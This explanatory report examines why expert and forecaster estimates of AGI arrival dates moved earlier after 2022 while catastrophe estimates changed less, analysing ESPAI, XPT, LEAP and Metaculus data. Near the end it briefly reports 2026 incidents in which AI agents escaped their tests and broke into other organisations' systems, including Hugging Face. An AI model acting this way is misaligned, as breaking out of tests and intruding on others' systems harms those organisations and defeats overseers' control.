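# Why forecasts of AGI dates moved more than estimates of AI catastrophe after 2022

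## What do AGI dates and catastrophe estimates measure?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Researchers have polled one another about when it might arrive since at least 2009, and in some of those polls they also asked how likely advanced AI is to end in disaster. An AGI date is the year by which a person or group thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe outcome.

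After 2022, forecast AGI dates moved earlier by a decade or more, while catastrophe estimates moved less, and less steadily. The two come from different questions, often put to different people, and the reported figures are calculated differently. They can therefore move by different amounts, even though an earlier arrival leaves less time to make a dangerous technology safe.

### Who answers

The best-known source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, it contacted every author it could find from those conferences, three others (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.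 The number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778.

Survey answers can change between rounds because different people were invited, even if nobody has changed their mind. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

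AI Impacts' survey had a response rate of 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. For the December 2024 round, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a rate of 10%, with 2,052 replies from 19,874 addresses. The researchers analyzed 1,580 of those replies after removing people they had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives a fairly good answer to the worry that people who fear AI are keener to take part. The invitation describes the topic as the future of AI progress and does not mention risk. In 2023, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave the same 5% median on extinction as everybody else.

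Other gaps in the sample are harder to correct. In 2023, people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and Portfolio reports the survey team's view that the 2024 sample probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that such samples may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. A constant bias would distort the level of the answers but leave the change between rounds mostly intact. It is unknown whether the bias stayed constant as the response rate fell from 17% to 10%.

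ESPAI is a long questionnaire, and each respondent sees a random part of it. In 2023, for example, one question on the arrival of human-level AI had 1,714 usable answers and another had 774. Because of the random assignment, each subgroup is a fair sample of those who took part, but its results are noisier because it is smaller.

AI Impacts draws a new sample for every round, so its headline figures compare one group of respondents with another. Some researchers have taken part more than once, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) mentions two papers that matched some respondents to their own answers from 2016.

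The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get better predictions out of experts, has surveyed the same people monthly since June 2025 as part of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel began with 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy organisations, along with members of the public and superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with outstanding records on short-range geopolitical questions. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both the first and eighth survey waves by spring 2026. The first question the institute repeated was about AI's overall impact on society by 2040, not about when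 AGI would arrive or how likely a catastrophe was.

The same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, in which participants made forecasts and then tried to persuade each other. Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risk, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. Because the tournament took place only once, it can't show on its own how estimates changed after 2022.

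Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can register, post a forecast and revise it later. One of its questions is when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. Some users update their forecasts, others leave old ones unchanged, and new people join, so the platform's figure can shift because forecasters changed their minds or because the group of forecasters changed.

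### How an AGI date comes about

In its main question, AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI. HLMI exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. It also tells them to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so a researcher who expects a war to halt progress has to leave that out when estimating the date.

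A random half of the respondents then receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take for the chance that HLMI is feasible to reach each one. The other half receive three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and give the probability that HLMI will be feasible by the end of each. The second format produces systematically later dates, and AI Impacts reports the two halves combined.

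Either way each respondent supplies three points that pair a year with a probability. The analysts fit a curve to them. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that mathematicians often apply to waiting times: it begins at zero today and climbs towards 100%, and two parameters control how soon it rises and how steeply. With three points and two parameters the fit is usually close without being exact. If Fᵢ(t) is the fitted probability, for respondent i, that HLMI arrives within t years, the aggregate curve for n respondents is the plain average

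F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the AGI date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

The year when the average of respondents' probability curves reaches 50% is a different measure from the median of their individual 50% years. The average also depends on how uncertain respondents are and on extreme answers. In the 2023 analysis, an answer of "never" was coded as 100 million years. Someone who answers that way throughout contributes a curve that stays near zero for the whole century, so the other respondents must average more than 50% for the overall average to reach 50%.

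AI Impacts asks a separate group about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the aggregate forecast reached 50% for HLMI in 2047 and for full automation of labour in 2116. The two events seem nearly the same, since it is hard to see which occupation would be left if machines could do every task. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ so much. Only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume undisrupted science, and respondents reach the automation question after considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may make them think of obstacles. A gap of 69 years between such similar events is a good reason not to rely on either date as a prediction. Changes in the dates over time are more reliable, provided the wording stays the same.

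For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition is less demanding than HLMI in that it excludes physical work such as laundry and surgery and allows the system to cost more than a human worker. But it requires the system to be on sale, while HLMI only has to be feasible.

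The institute also split its date question in two. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, then the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. That 2050 is not directly comparable with ESPAI's 2047, because it is the halfway point only of the futures in which AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, the overall chance reaches 50% in the year by which AGI has arrived in 62.5% of those futures (0.5 divided by 0.8). The panel's median for the 75% point was 2065, so the year with an overall 50% chance of AGI falls between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

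### How a catastrophe estimate comes about

Here the respondent types in one percentage. Nobody fits a curve, and usually there is no year attached.

AI Impacts randomly assigns each ESPAI respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. In the general version, respondents give the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by the human species. The second version covers only outcomes caused by people's inability to control future advanced AI systems. The third, which AI Impacts introduced in 2023, limits the general version to the next 100 years.

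Separately, all respondents answer a question about the long-run effects of HLMI. They assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the latter. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives these results for that year:

| ESPAI question, 2023 | Deadline | Assumes HLMI will exist? | Median | Mean |
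|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar, general | None | No | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or similar, through inability to control AI | None | No | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar, within 100 years | 100 years from the survey | No | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact of HLMI | None | Yes | 5% | 9% |

The medians in the first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the group that saw the narrower wording gave the higher median. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but the groups were random and numbered 1,321 and 661, so differences between them probably don't explain the gap. Wording alone can apparently shift the median by five points, so a median that moves from 5% to 10% may not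 reflect a change in opinion.

The three extinction versions also cover futures in which people survive but have permanently lost any say over their affairs. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and suspects from respondents' written comments that the share may be low.

Other sources define catastrophe differently. XPT participants estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP defines a catastrophe as AI directly killing over a tenth of humanity within five years, with deadlines of 2030, 2050 and 2100. An engineered plague that killed a billion people could count for LEAP but not for XPT. Of the three, only ESPAI would count a permanent takeover that killed no one.

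The deadlines also differ. A fixed deadline of 2100 gets a year closer every year, while "the next 100 years" always ends a century after the survey, which is 2123 for someone answering in 2023.

### Medians, means and conditional risk

Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 16%. If the middle researcher's estimate rises to 10% and the others don't change, the median doubles but the mean rises only to 17%. If instead the most worried researcher goes from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 22% and the median stays at 5%. Individual estimates can therefore change a lot without changing the median.

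Real answers are skewed in the same way. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites the quartiles from December 2024: a quarter of respondents answered 1% or below, half answered 10% or below, and a quarter answered 25% or above, with some as high as 100%. The high answers pull the mean above the median, and Portfolio reports a mean of 18.3% on the general question. Medians also don't always add up to 100%. In 2023, each respondent divided 100% among five outcomes of HLMI, and the five means add up to 100%, but the five medians add up to only 75%.

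The researcher who said 5% might think that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Leaving aside disasters from weaker AI, her overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.10, or 5%. A colleague who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2100, and gives it a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, would report the same estimate. Their conditional risks, the probabilities of catastrophe given that AGI arrives, are 10% and 5%. Nobody can recover them from the overall estimate alone.

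ESPAI's question about "extremely bad" outcomes measures a conditional risk, because respondents assume that HLMI arrives. The general extinction question combines the chance that HLMI arrives with the danger if it does. Neither question specifies an arrival date, although conditional risk may well depend on it. The researcher with the 10% estimate might say 20% for AGI in 2030 and 5% for AGI in 2090. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to measuring this in LEAP, where panellists estimated the probability of the same catastrophe twice, once assuming that AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and once assuming that by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

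## How far did AGI dates move?

ESPAI, the AI Impacts survey, has the longest run of comparable dates. In 2016, the surveyed researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. That date had barely changed by 2022, but it moved to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in December 2024. The date for full automation of labour moved earlier by even more years, though it is still close to the end of the century.

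| ESPAI round | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | 50% date for full automation of labour | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | after 2121 | more than 105 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The last row gives the results of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026), as Portfolio reports them. For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put HLMI at 2059. Grace and colleagues later gave 2060 because they had cleaned the data better and made small changes to the code. They also report that the forecast date for full automation was more than sixty years after the one for HLMI in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, which is the basis for "after 2121".

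AI Impacts wrote in 2022 that the HLMI timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016. Six of those years had passed in the meantime, so a researcher who had expected HLMI in 2060 all along would be six years closer to it without having changed her mind. The forecast calendar date is a better measure of changes in opinion. It moved one or two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, and another 17 or 18 years earlier between 2022 and the end of 2024. More than two thirds of the second shift came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

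The number of years away is more useful for comparing the two questions. From 2022 to 2023, the wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24 and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93, a drop of about 35% in each case. By December 2024, both waits were roughly half what they had been in 2022. The wait for full automation fell by more years only because it was longer to begin with. Different people answer the two questions, so the similar percentage declines are good evidence that the shift doesn't depend on the wording of either one.

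Grace and colleagues report other signs that the 2023 fall was real. For full automation, the change was statistically significant (p = 0.0052) among respondents asked to name years for given probabilities. For HLMI, answers to that type of question put the 50% date 17 years away, while answers from respondents asked for the probability by given years put it 34 years away. Both are shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from the 2022 round.

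A change in who answered could explain only a little of the shift. In 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did. Even if their share of the sample had risen by 20 percentage points, a very large change, the combined date would have moved by only about two years.

Forecasts for narrower achievements moved much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023, and on average the 50% date moved one year earlier. The dates had less room to move because researchers already expected most of these tasks within about a decade. But eleven of the 32 dates moved later, which suggests that researchers did not simply come to see everything as closer.

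### Before 2022

A 13-year fall means more if the date was stable beforehand, and a survey conducted between the first two AI Impacts rounds suggests it was stable from 2016 to 2019. In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. The 289 usable forecasts gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The survey defined this as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is a lower bar than AI Impacts' "every task". When the researchers applied their own method to the 2016 AI Impacts answers, they got 2058, and they found no significant difference between the 2016 and 2019 curves.

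Zhang and colleagues also repeated the original HLMI question to all 352 people who had answered it in 2016. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. This group's date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, chance could have produced this 14-year change. The 2023 ESPAI date for HLMI is based on 1,714 answers, so chance is a much less likely explanation for its fall.

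Between 2016 and 2019, the expected dates for some milestones came forward by as much as 25 years while the AGI date stayed the same. For example, researchers in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestselling novel by 2059, and those in 2019 said 2034. From 2022 to 2023, the AGI date came forward by 13 years while the dates for individual tasks moved by one year. The AGI date may be closer to a general impression of how the field is going, and researchers don't seem to work it out by adding up the steps needed to get there.

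Older surveys gave earlier dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median 50% date of around 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence, and a 90% date of 2075, from a poll first published in 2014. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys since 1972, most of which gave dates between 2035 and 2050, and noted that forecasts had shifted later since 2016. The dates from the latest ESPAI rounds, 2047 and 2042, are therefore back in the range that earlier surveys found. The comparison is loose because definitions varied between surveys, but the change is bigger when measured from 2016 or 2022 than from 2014.

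### Metaculus and the expert panels

Metaculus has two long-running questions on AGI dates. One is when a single system will pass a short list of tests for "weakly general AI", and the other is when the "first general AI system" will pass a harder set. On 31 October 2022, the community gave a 50% chance of these happening by 2028 and 2040 respectively, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT tournament's AGI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute.

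Much of the drop had already happened by then, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar quotes one tournament team as noting that the date for weakly general AI had moved six years closer that year, which implies a date of about 2034 at the start of the year. The same team gave 2042 for AGI and said that date had moved 15 years closer in recent months, which implies an earlier date of about 2057. These starting dates are approximate because they come from the team's passing remarks, not from Metaculus's records. The team connected the drop with new language and image models, including GPT-3, LaMDA, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. The academic researchers' date, by contrast, hardly moved until the 2023 round.

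Between October 2022 and July 2026, the Metaculus date for the first general AI system moved about eight years earlier, to October 2032, while the date for weakly general AI ended up roughly where it started. The weakly general AI date was April 2027 in August 2025, but by July 2026 it had slipped 16 months, to August 2028, on Metaculus's question list.

A forecast date can be expected to slip somewhat when it is close and the event hasn't happened. Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance that a system will pass the tests within the next year. If none does, their 50% date moves back to what used to be their 60% date (20% plus half of the remaining 80%), even if they have learned only that it hasn't happened yet. A slip of 16 months therefore need not mean that forecasters became more sceptical about AI progress.

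The Forecasting Research Institute's two projects give a less dramatic picture.

| Group | When | What has to arrive | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | One system that passes four tests | 2060 |
| XPT experts | October 2022 | The same | 2046 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Agreement by most of the panel that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

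The four tests in XPT were a two-hour adversarial Turing test, questions from many expert fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Only 23 or 24 experts answered. The superforecasters gave a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, which includes almost every other date in the literature.

The rows aren't comparable, because the definitions differ and because LEAP's dates leave out the futures in which AGI doesn't arrive this century. Counting those futures would make the LEAP dates later. A direct comparison would put superforecasters' dates 13 years earlier and experts' dates four years later, so the 13 years may overstate how much superforecasters changed. There is no sign in these two projects that experts now expect AGI sooner than experts did in 2022.

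LEAP alone can't yet show how far AGI dates moved, because there are no earlier LEAP dates to compare with those from spring 2026. The wording of its AGI question also matters, because the answer depends on what a majority of the panel will accept as AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute had already run into trouble with questions about what panellists will say. Its *Introducing LEAP* corrects an earlier result that the institute had reported as a plain probability, when the average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panellists would say, in 2030, that AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario.

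A much smaller poll, with different respondents and a looser definition of AGI, produced earlier dates. In October 2026, Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The middle respondent therefore expects AGI around 2030. Cybernews defined AGI only as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. It also asked for a single time span rather than probabilities, so the result can't extend the ESPAI series to 2026.

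### Why are HLMI and full automation 56 years apart?

The gap between ESPAI's two dates has narrowed from about 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, but Portfolio reports that the survey team still can't explain it.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the gap between HLMI and full automation in the raw 2023 answers, so the statistical analysis didn't create it. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. Among those asked for the probability within a set number of years, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and full automation only a 10% chance within 50 years.

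One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people answering the other question may be allowing for wars or collapses. The medians show roughly how much disruption this would require. If full automation has at least a 50% chance within 50 years if science continues undisturbed and no chance otherwise, then an overall figure of 10% means that science has at most a 20% chance of continuing undisturbed (0.10 divided by 0.50). Researchers would have to put the chance of a major disruption at 80% or more. This calculation is rough because the medians come from different people, but few researchers can be that pessimistic. Disruption probably accounts for a small part of the gap.

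The questions leading up to the one about full automation seem a better explanation. Respondents first give dates for four particular jobs, then have to think of a job that will be among the last to be automated. They most often pick one in computing and mathematics or in the sciences, so they have a hard case in mind when they reach the main question. HLMI also requires AI to do the hardest task, but the HLMI question doesn't prompt people to think of one. Grace and colleagues also mention two possible misreadings. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may estimate when employers will adopt AI even though the question tells them to consider only feasibility.

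ESPAI defines HLMI as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* instead describes it as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The gap would be less puzzling under this weaker definition, because AI would naturally meet it decades before it could do the last occupation.

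During the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and about 75% by 2100. In a questionnaire over the following months, 78 superforecasters gave a median of only 13% for AGI by 2070, a lower probability despite a deadline twenty years later. The questionnaire defined AGI as cheap systems that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The two groups overlapped but were not identical, and the questionnaire's definition is stricter, but a difference this large shows that any single AGI date deserves little weight.

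### Does the calculation change the date?

Fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and combining the curves both involve choices, and Adamczewski reran the 2023 data with different ones.

Replacing the gamma curve hardly changed the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. Some fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which makes the odds 777 times higher. Adamczewski tried curves of his own design that go through all three of a respondent's points exactly, as well as several standard families.

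How the individual curves are combined matters more, though mainly far from the 50% mark. Suppose three people give chances of 5%, 10% and 75% for AGI by 2040, and 20%, 95% and 99% by 2100. The mean, which AI Impacts uses, is 30% for 2040 and about 71% for 2100, while the median is 10% and 95%. The median starts lower and finishes higher, so it makes the group look more certain about when AGI will come. In the ESPAI data, the mean and median curves cross near 50%, so the year usually quoted, when the chance reaches 50%, changes little with the method. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of each gamma parameter, which moved the 2016 survey's date by only three years, from 2061 to 2058.

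Adamczewski also combined the two questions, on the grounds that they are two ways of asking the same thing, and gave each equal weight. His table compares the results:

| 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean, gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation only, mean, gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median, exact curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

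Adamczewski's figure of 2110 for full automation is slightly earlier than the published 2116. Respondents are divided on full automation, with one large group putting its probability by 2100 near zero and another putting it near 100%. The mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because the sceptics' probabilities stay low for centuries, but the sceptics stop holding down the median once they are outnumbered. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice.

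Combining the questions makes the 2023 survey's date 26 years later than 2047, a bigger difference than the change in the HLMI date since 2016. Adamczewski reanalysed only the 2023 round, so there are no combined dates from earlier rounds for comparison. But the expected waits for both questions shrank by about the same proportion after 2022, so a combined date would almost certainly have moved earlier too. The direction of the shift is therefore much more certain than the date itself.

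Most readers see only the earlier date. AI Impacts admitted in 2022 that its headline figure was biased because it left out the answers on full automation. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

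## How far did catastrophe estimates move?

In AI Impacts' survey, researchers' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023 on the one question they answered in all three rounds. On the general extinction question, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. The claim that risk estimates stood still while AGI dates moved is therefore right for the period up to 2023, but the latest round qualifies it.

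| ESPAI question (median answers) | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact of HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% | no figure |
| Extinction or similar, general | not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar, through inability to control AI | not asked | 10% | 10% | no figure |
| Extinction or similar, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | no figure |

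The medians up to 2023 come from AI Impacts, which lists 5%, 5% and 10% for 2022 without matching each number to a question. The table places the 10% under the question about inability to control AI, on the assumption that it belongs there as it did in 2023. For December 2024, Portfolio gives a median only for the general question.

Only the row that assumes HLMI arrives goes back to 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports that first round, gives median chances of 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. The steady 5% is therefore evidence about risk conditional on HLMI arriving. AI Impacts has asked about the overall chance of catastrophe only since 2022, so the finding that this estimate was unchanged rests on just two survey rounds, a year apart.

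The dates and the risk estimates also moved at different times. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 12 or 13 years earlier, while none of the three risk medians changed. Between 2023 and December 2024, the date moved another five years earlier and the general risk median doubled. If researchers raised their risk estimates whenever they brought their dates forward, the bigger change in dates should have come with the bigger change in risk. But two intervals are too few to rule out coincidence, and researchers may have taken a year or so to work out what earlier AGI would mean.

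### The rise in December 2024

The mean on the general question rose from 16.2% to 18.3%, much less than the median did. Answers cluster at 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. Portfolio also gives a mean of 18.2% for the three extinction questions combined. In 2023, about half the respondents saw the general question and about a quarter saw each of the other two. Weighting the means by those shares gives a combined mean of about 16.6% for that year. By either measure, the mean rose about two points.

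The share of researchers who gave at least 10% is another way to measure the change. In 2023 it was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, as Grace and colleagues report. The 38% is for "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI. For the three extinction questions, IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes a range of 41.2% to 51.4%, and describes these researchers as giving a chance "greater than 10 percent". That can't be right. If 51.4% of a group had answered above 10%, the group's median would have been above 10% as well, and no median was. The range has to include people who answered exactly 10%. (The article also calls the 5% medians "mean" predictions, although the mean on the general question was more than three times as high.)

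In December 2024, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the three extinction questions combined, and 26% gave at least 25%. The comparable 2023 share for the 10% threshold was between 44% and 48%, so the rise was between three and seven percentage points. The 2023 estimate weights the three questions by how many people saw them. The top of the 2023 range, also about 51%, must be the share for the question about inability to control AI, because only that question had a median of 10%. One of the other two questions had a share of 41.2%, and neither can have passed 50%, because their medians were 5%.

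With samples this large, random sampling alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.6 points. A seven-point rise is far too large to be due to chance, though a three-point rise could just about be.

The fall in the response rate from 15% to 10% is a harder problem. If 15% had replied again, AI Impacts would have had about 670 more answers to the extinction questions. If only 35% of those extra people had put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, the combined share would have been 46%, in the middle of the 2023 range, and there would have been no rise. So the lower response rate could explain the rise, but only if the missing researchers were much less worried than the ones who answered.

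There is slight evidence that some sceptics avoid the survey, though it comes from only 12 people out of tens of thousands and can't settle the question. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined the survey say why, and two of the 12 whose reasons it counted wanted to prevent effects they expected the research to have, such as more advocacy for slowing AI down. As evidence against the concern, the 2016 survey had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 one but the same 5% median for "extremely bad" outcomes.

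The mix of respondents also affects the results. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave higher median estimates of extinction risk and earlier HLMI dates than the rest, and they were 84% as likely as average to take part. If more of them replied in 2024, the risk estimates would have risen and the dates would have moved earlier without anybody changing their mind. Women, about one in ten of the researchers invited, took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. There are so few of them that a change in their response rate would make little difference.

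Answers to another question in the same survey moved in the same direction as the extinction median. AI Impacts asks what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. According to Portfolio, the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Overall, 34% preferred a faster pace in 2024, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Together, the figures suggest that researchers became slightly more worried between 2023 and the end of 2024, but they don't support the conclusion that the typical researcher came to think AI twice as dangerous.

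AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later. The answers can't reflect events in 2026, including the incidents in which AI agents got out of their tests and broke into other organisations' systems.

### Superforecasters and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI risk in both the XPT and LEAP, using the same threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. LEAP's panellists answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Insider.gr, a Greek news site, gives the panel's overall medians in its report on a Bloomberg article.

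| Group | When | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP superforecasters | May–June 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Superforecasters are the closest to a comparable group, because the institute selects them in much the same way each time, even if the individuals differ. Their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century rose only slightly, from 2.13% to 2.4%. Over the same period, their median AGI date moved from 2060 to 2047, although that comparison may overstate the change.

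The estimate for 2030, by contrast, rose tenfold, even though the time remaining had shrunk from about eight years to four and a half. The estimated risk per year therefore rose roughly eighteenfold. In 2022 the estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was about 0.5% of the chance by 2100, and in 2026 it was about 4%. Superforecasters may now expect some of the risk to come earlier, while their total for the century is about the same. The evidence for this is thin, because few people can tell a probability of one in ten thousand from one in a thousand with any confidence, and a median that small depends heavily on how the forecasters in the middle rounded.

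The experts' estimates of catastrophe by 2100 fell from 12% in the XPT to 5% in LEAP, but a change in who counted as an expert could easily produce the whole drop. The XPT's figure comes from specialists in AI risk, and people who expect AI to be dangerous have more reason than others to enter that field. LEAP's experts come from a wider range of fields. The drop is therefore very unlikely to mean that experts became calmer, and it can't be used as evidence that expert concern lagged behind AGI dates.

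The 5% also depends on the assumed speed of AI progress. It lies between the medians that LEAP's experts gave for slow and for rapid progress.

XPT participants also estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts. Both groups thought a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was several times as likely as one that kills nearly everyone. Reports often quote only the higher extinction figure. For example, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites the tournament for a chance "near 3 per cent" but omits the superforecasters' median, which was about an eighth of that. The Forecasting Research Institute's account of the 2026 risk questions covers the 10% threshold, so it gives no later extinction estimate to compare with the XPT's.

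LEAP's risk estimates are the most recent of these aggregates, but even they slightly predate the events that alarmed many people in 2026. The panel finished answering on 10 June, and OpenAI disclosed in late July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

### Groups measured only once

Metaculus, where forecast AGI dates began to drop earliest, has a long record of those dates but no usable series for AI catastrophe. One Metaculus figure, a 3.99% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, has been quoted alongside the XPT's results. It falls between the 2.13% given by the tournament's superforecasters and the 12% given by its experts. But without dated readings from before and after 2022, this figure can't show whether Metaculus users became more worried as their AGI dates came forward.

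Most other surveys that mention AI risk have the same limitation. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with a 10% median for extinction or disempowerment, since a researcher may put the chance of disaster at one in ten and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The survey measured researchers' main concern, and only once, so it can't show whether their estimates of the chance of disaster changed.

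Of these surveys, only the small Cybernews poll of October 2026 came after that summer's incidents. According to Playtech, 30.4% of its respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. 48.5% expected AI's long-term impact on humanity to be very or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative.

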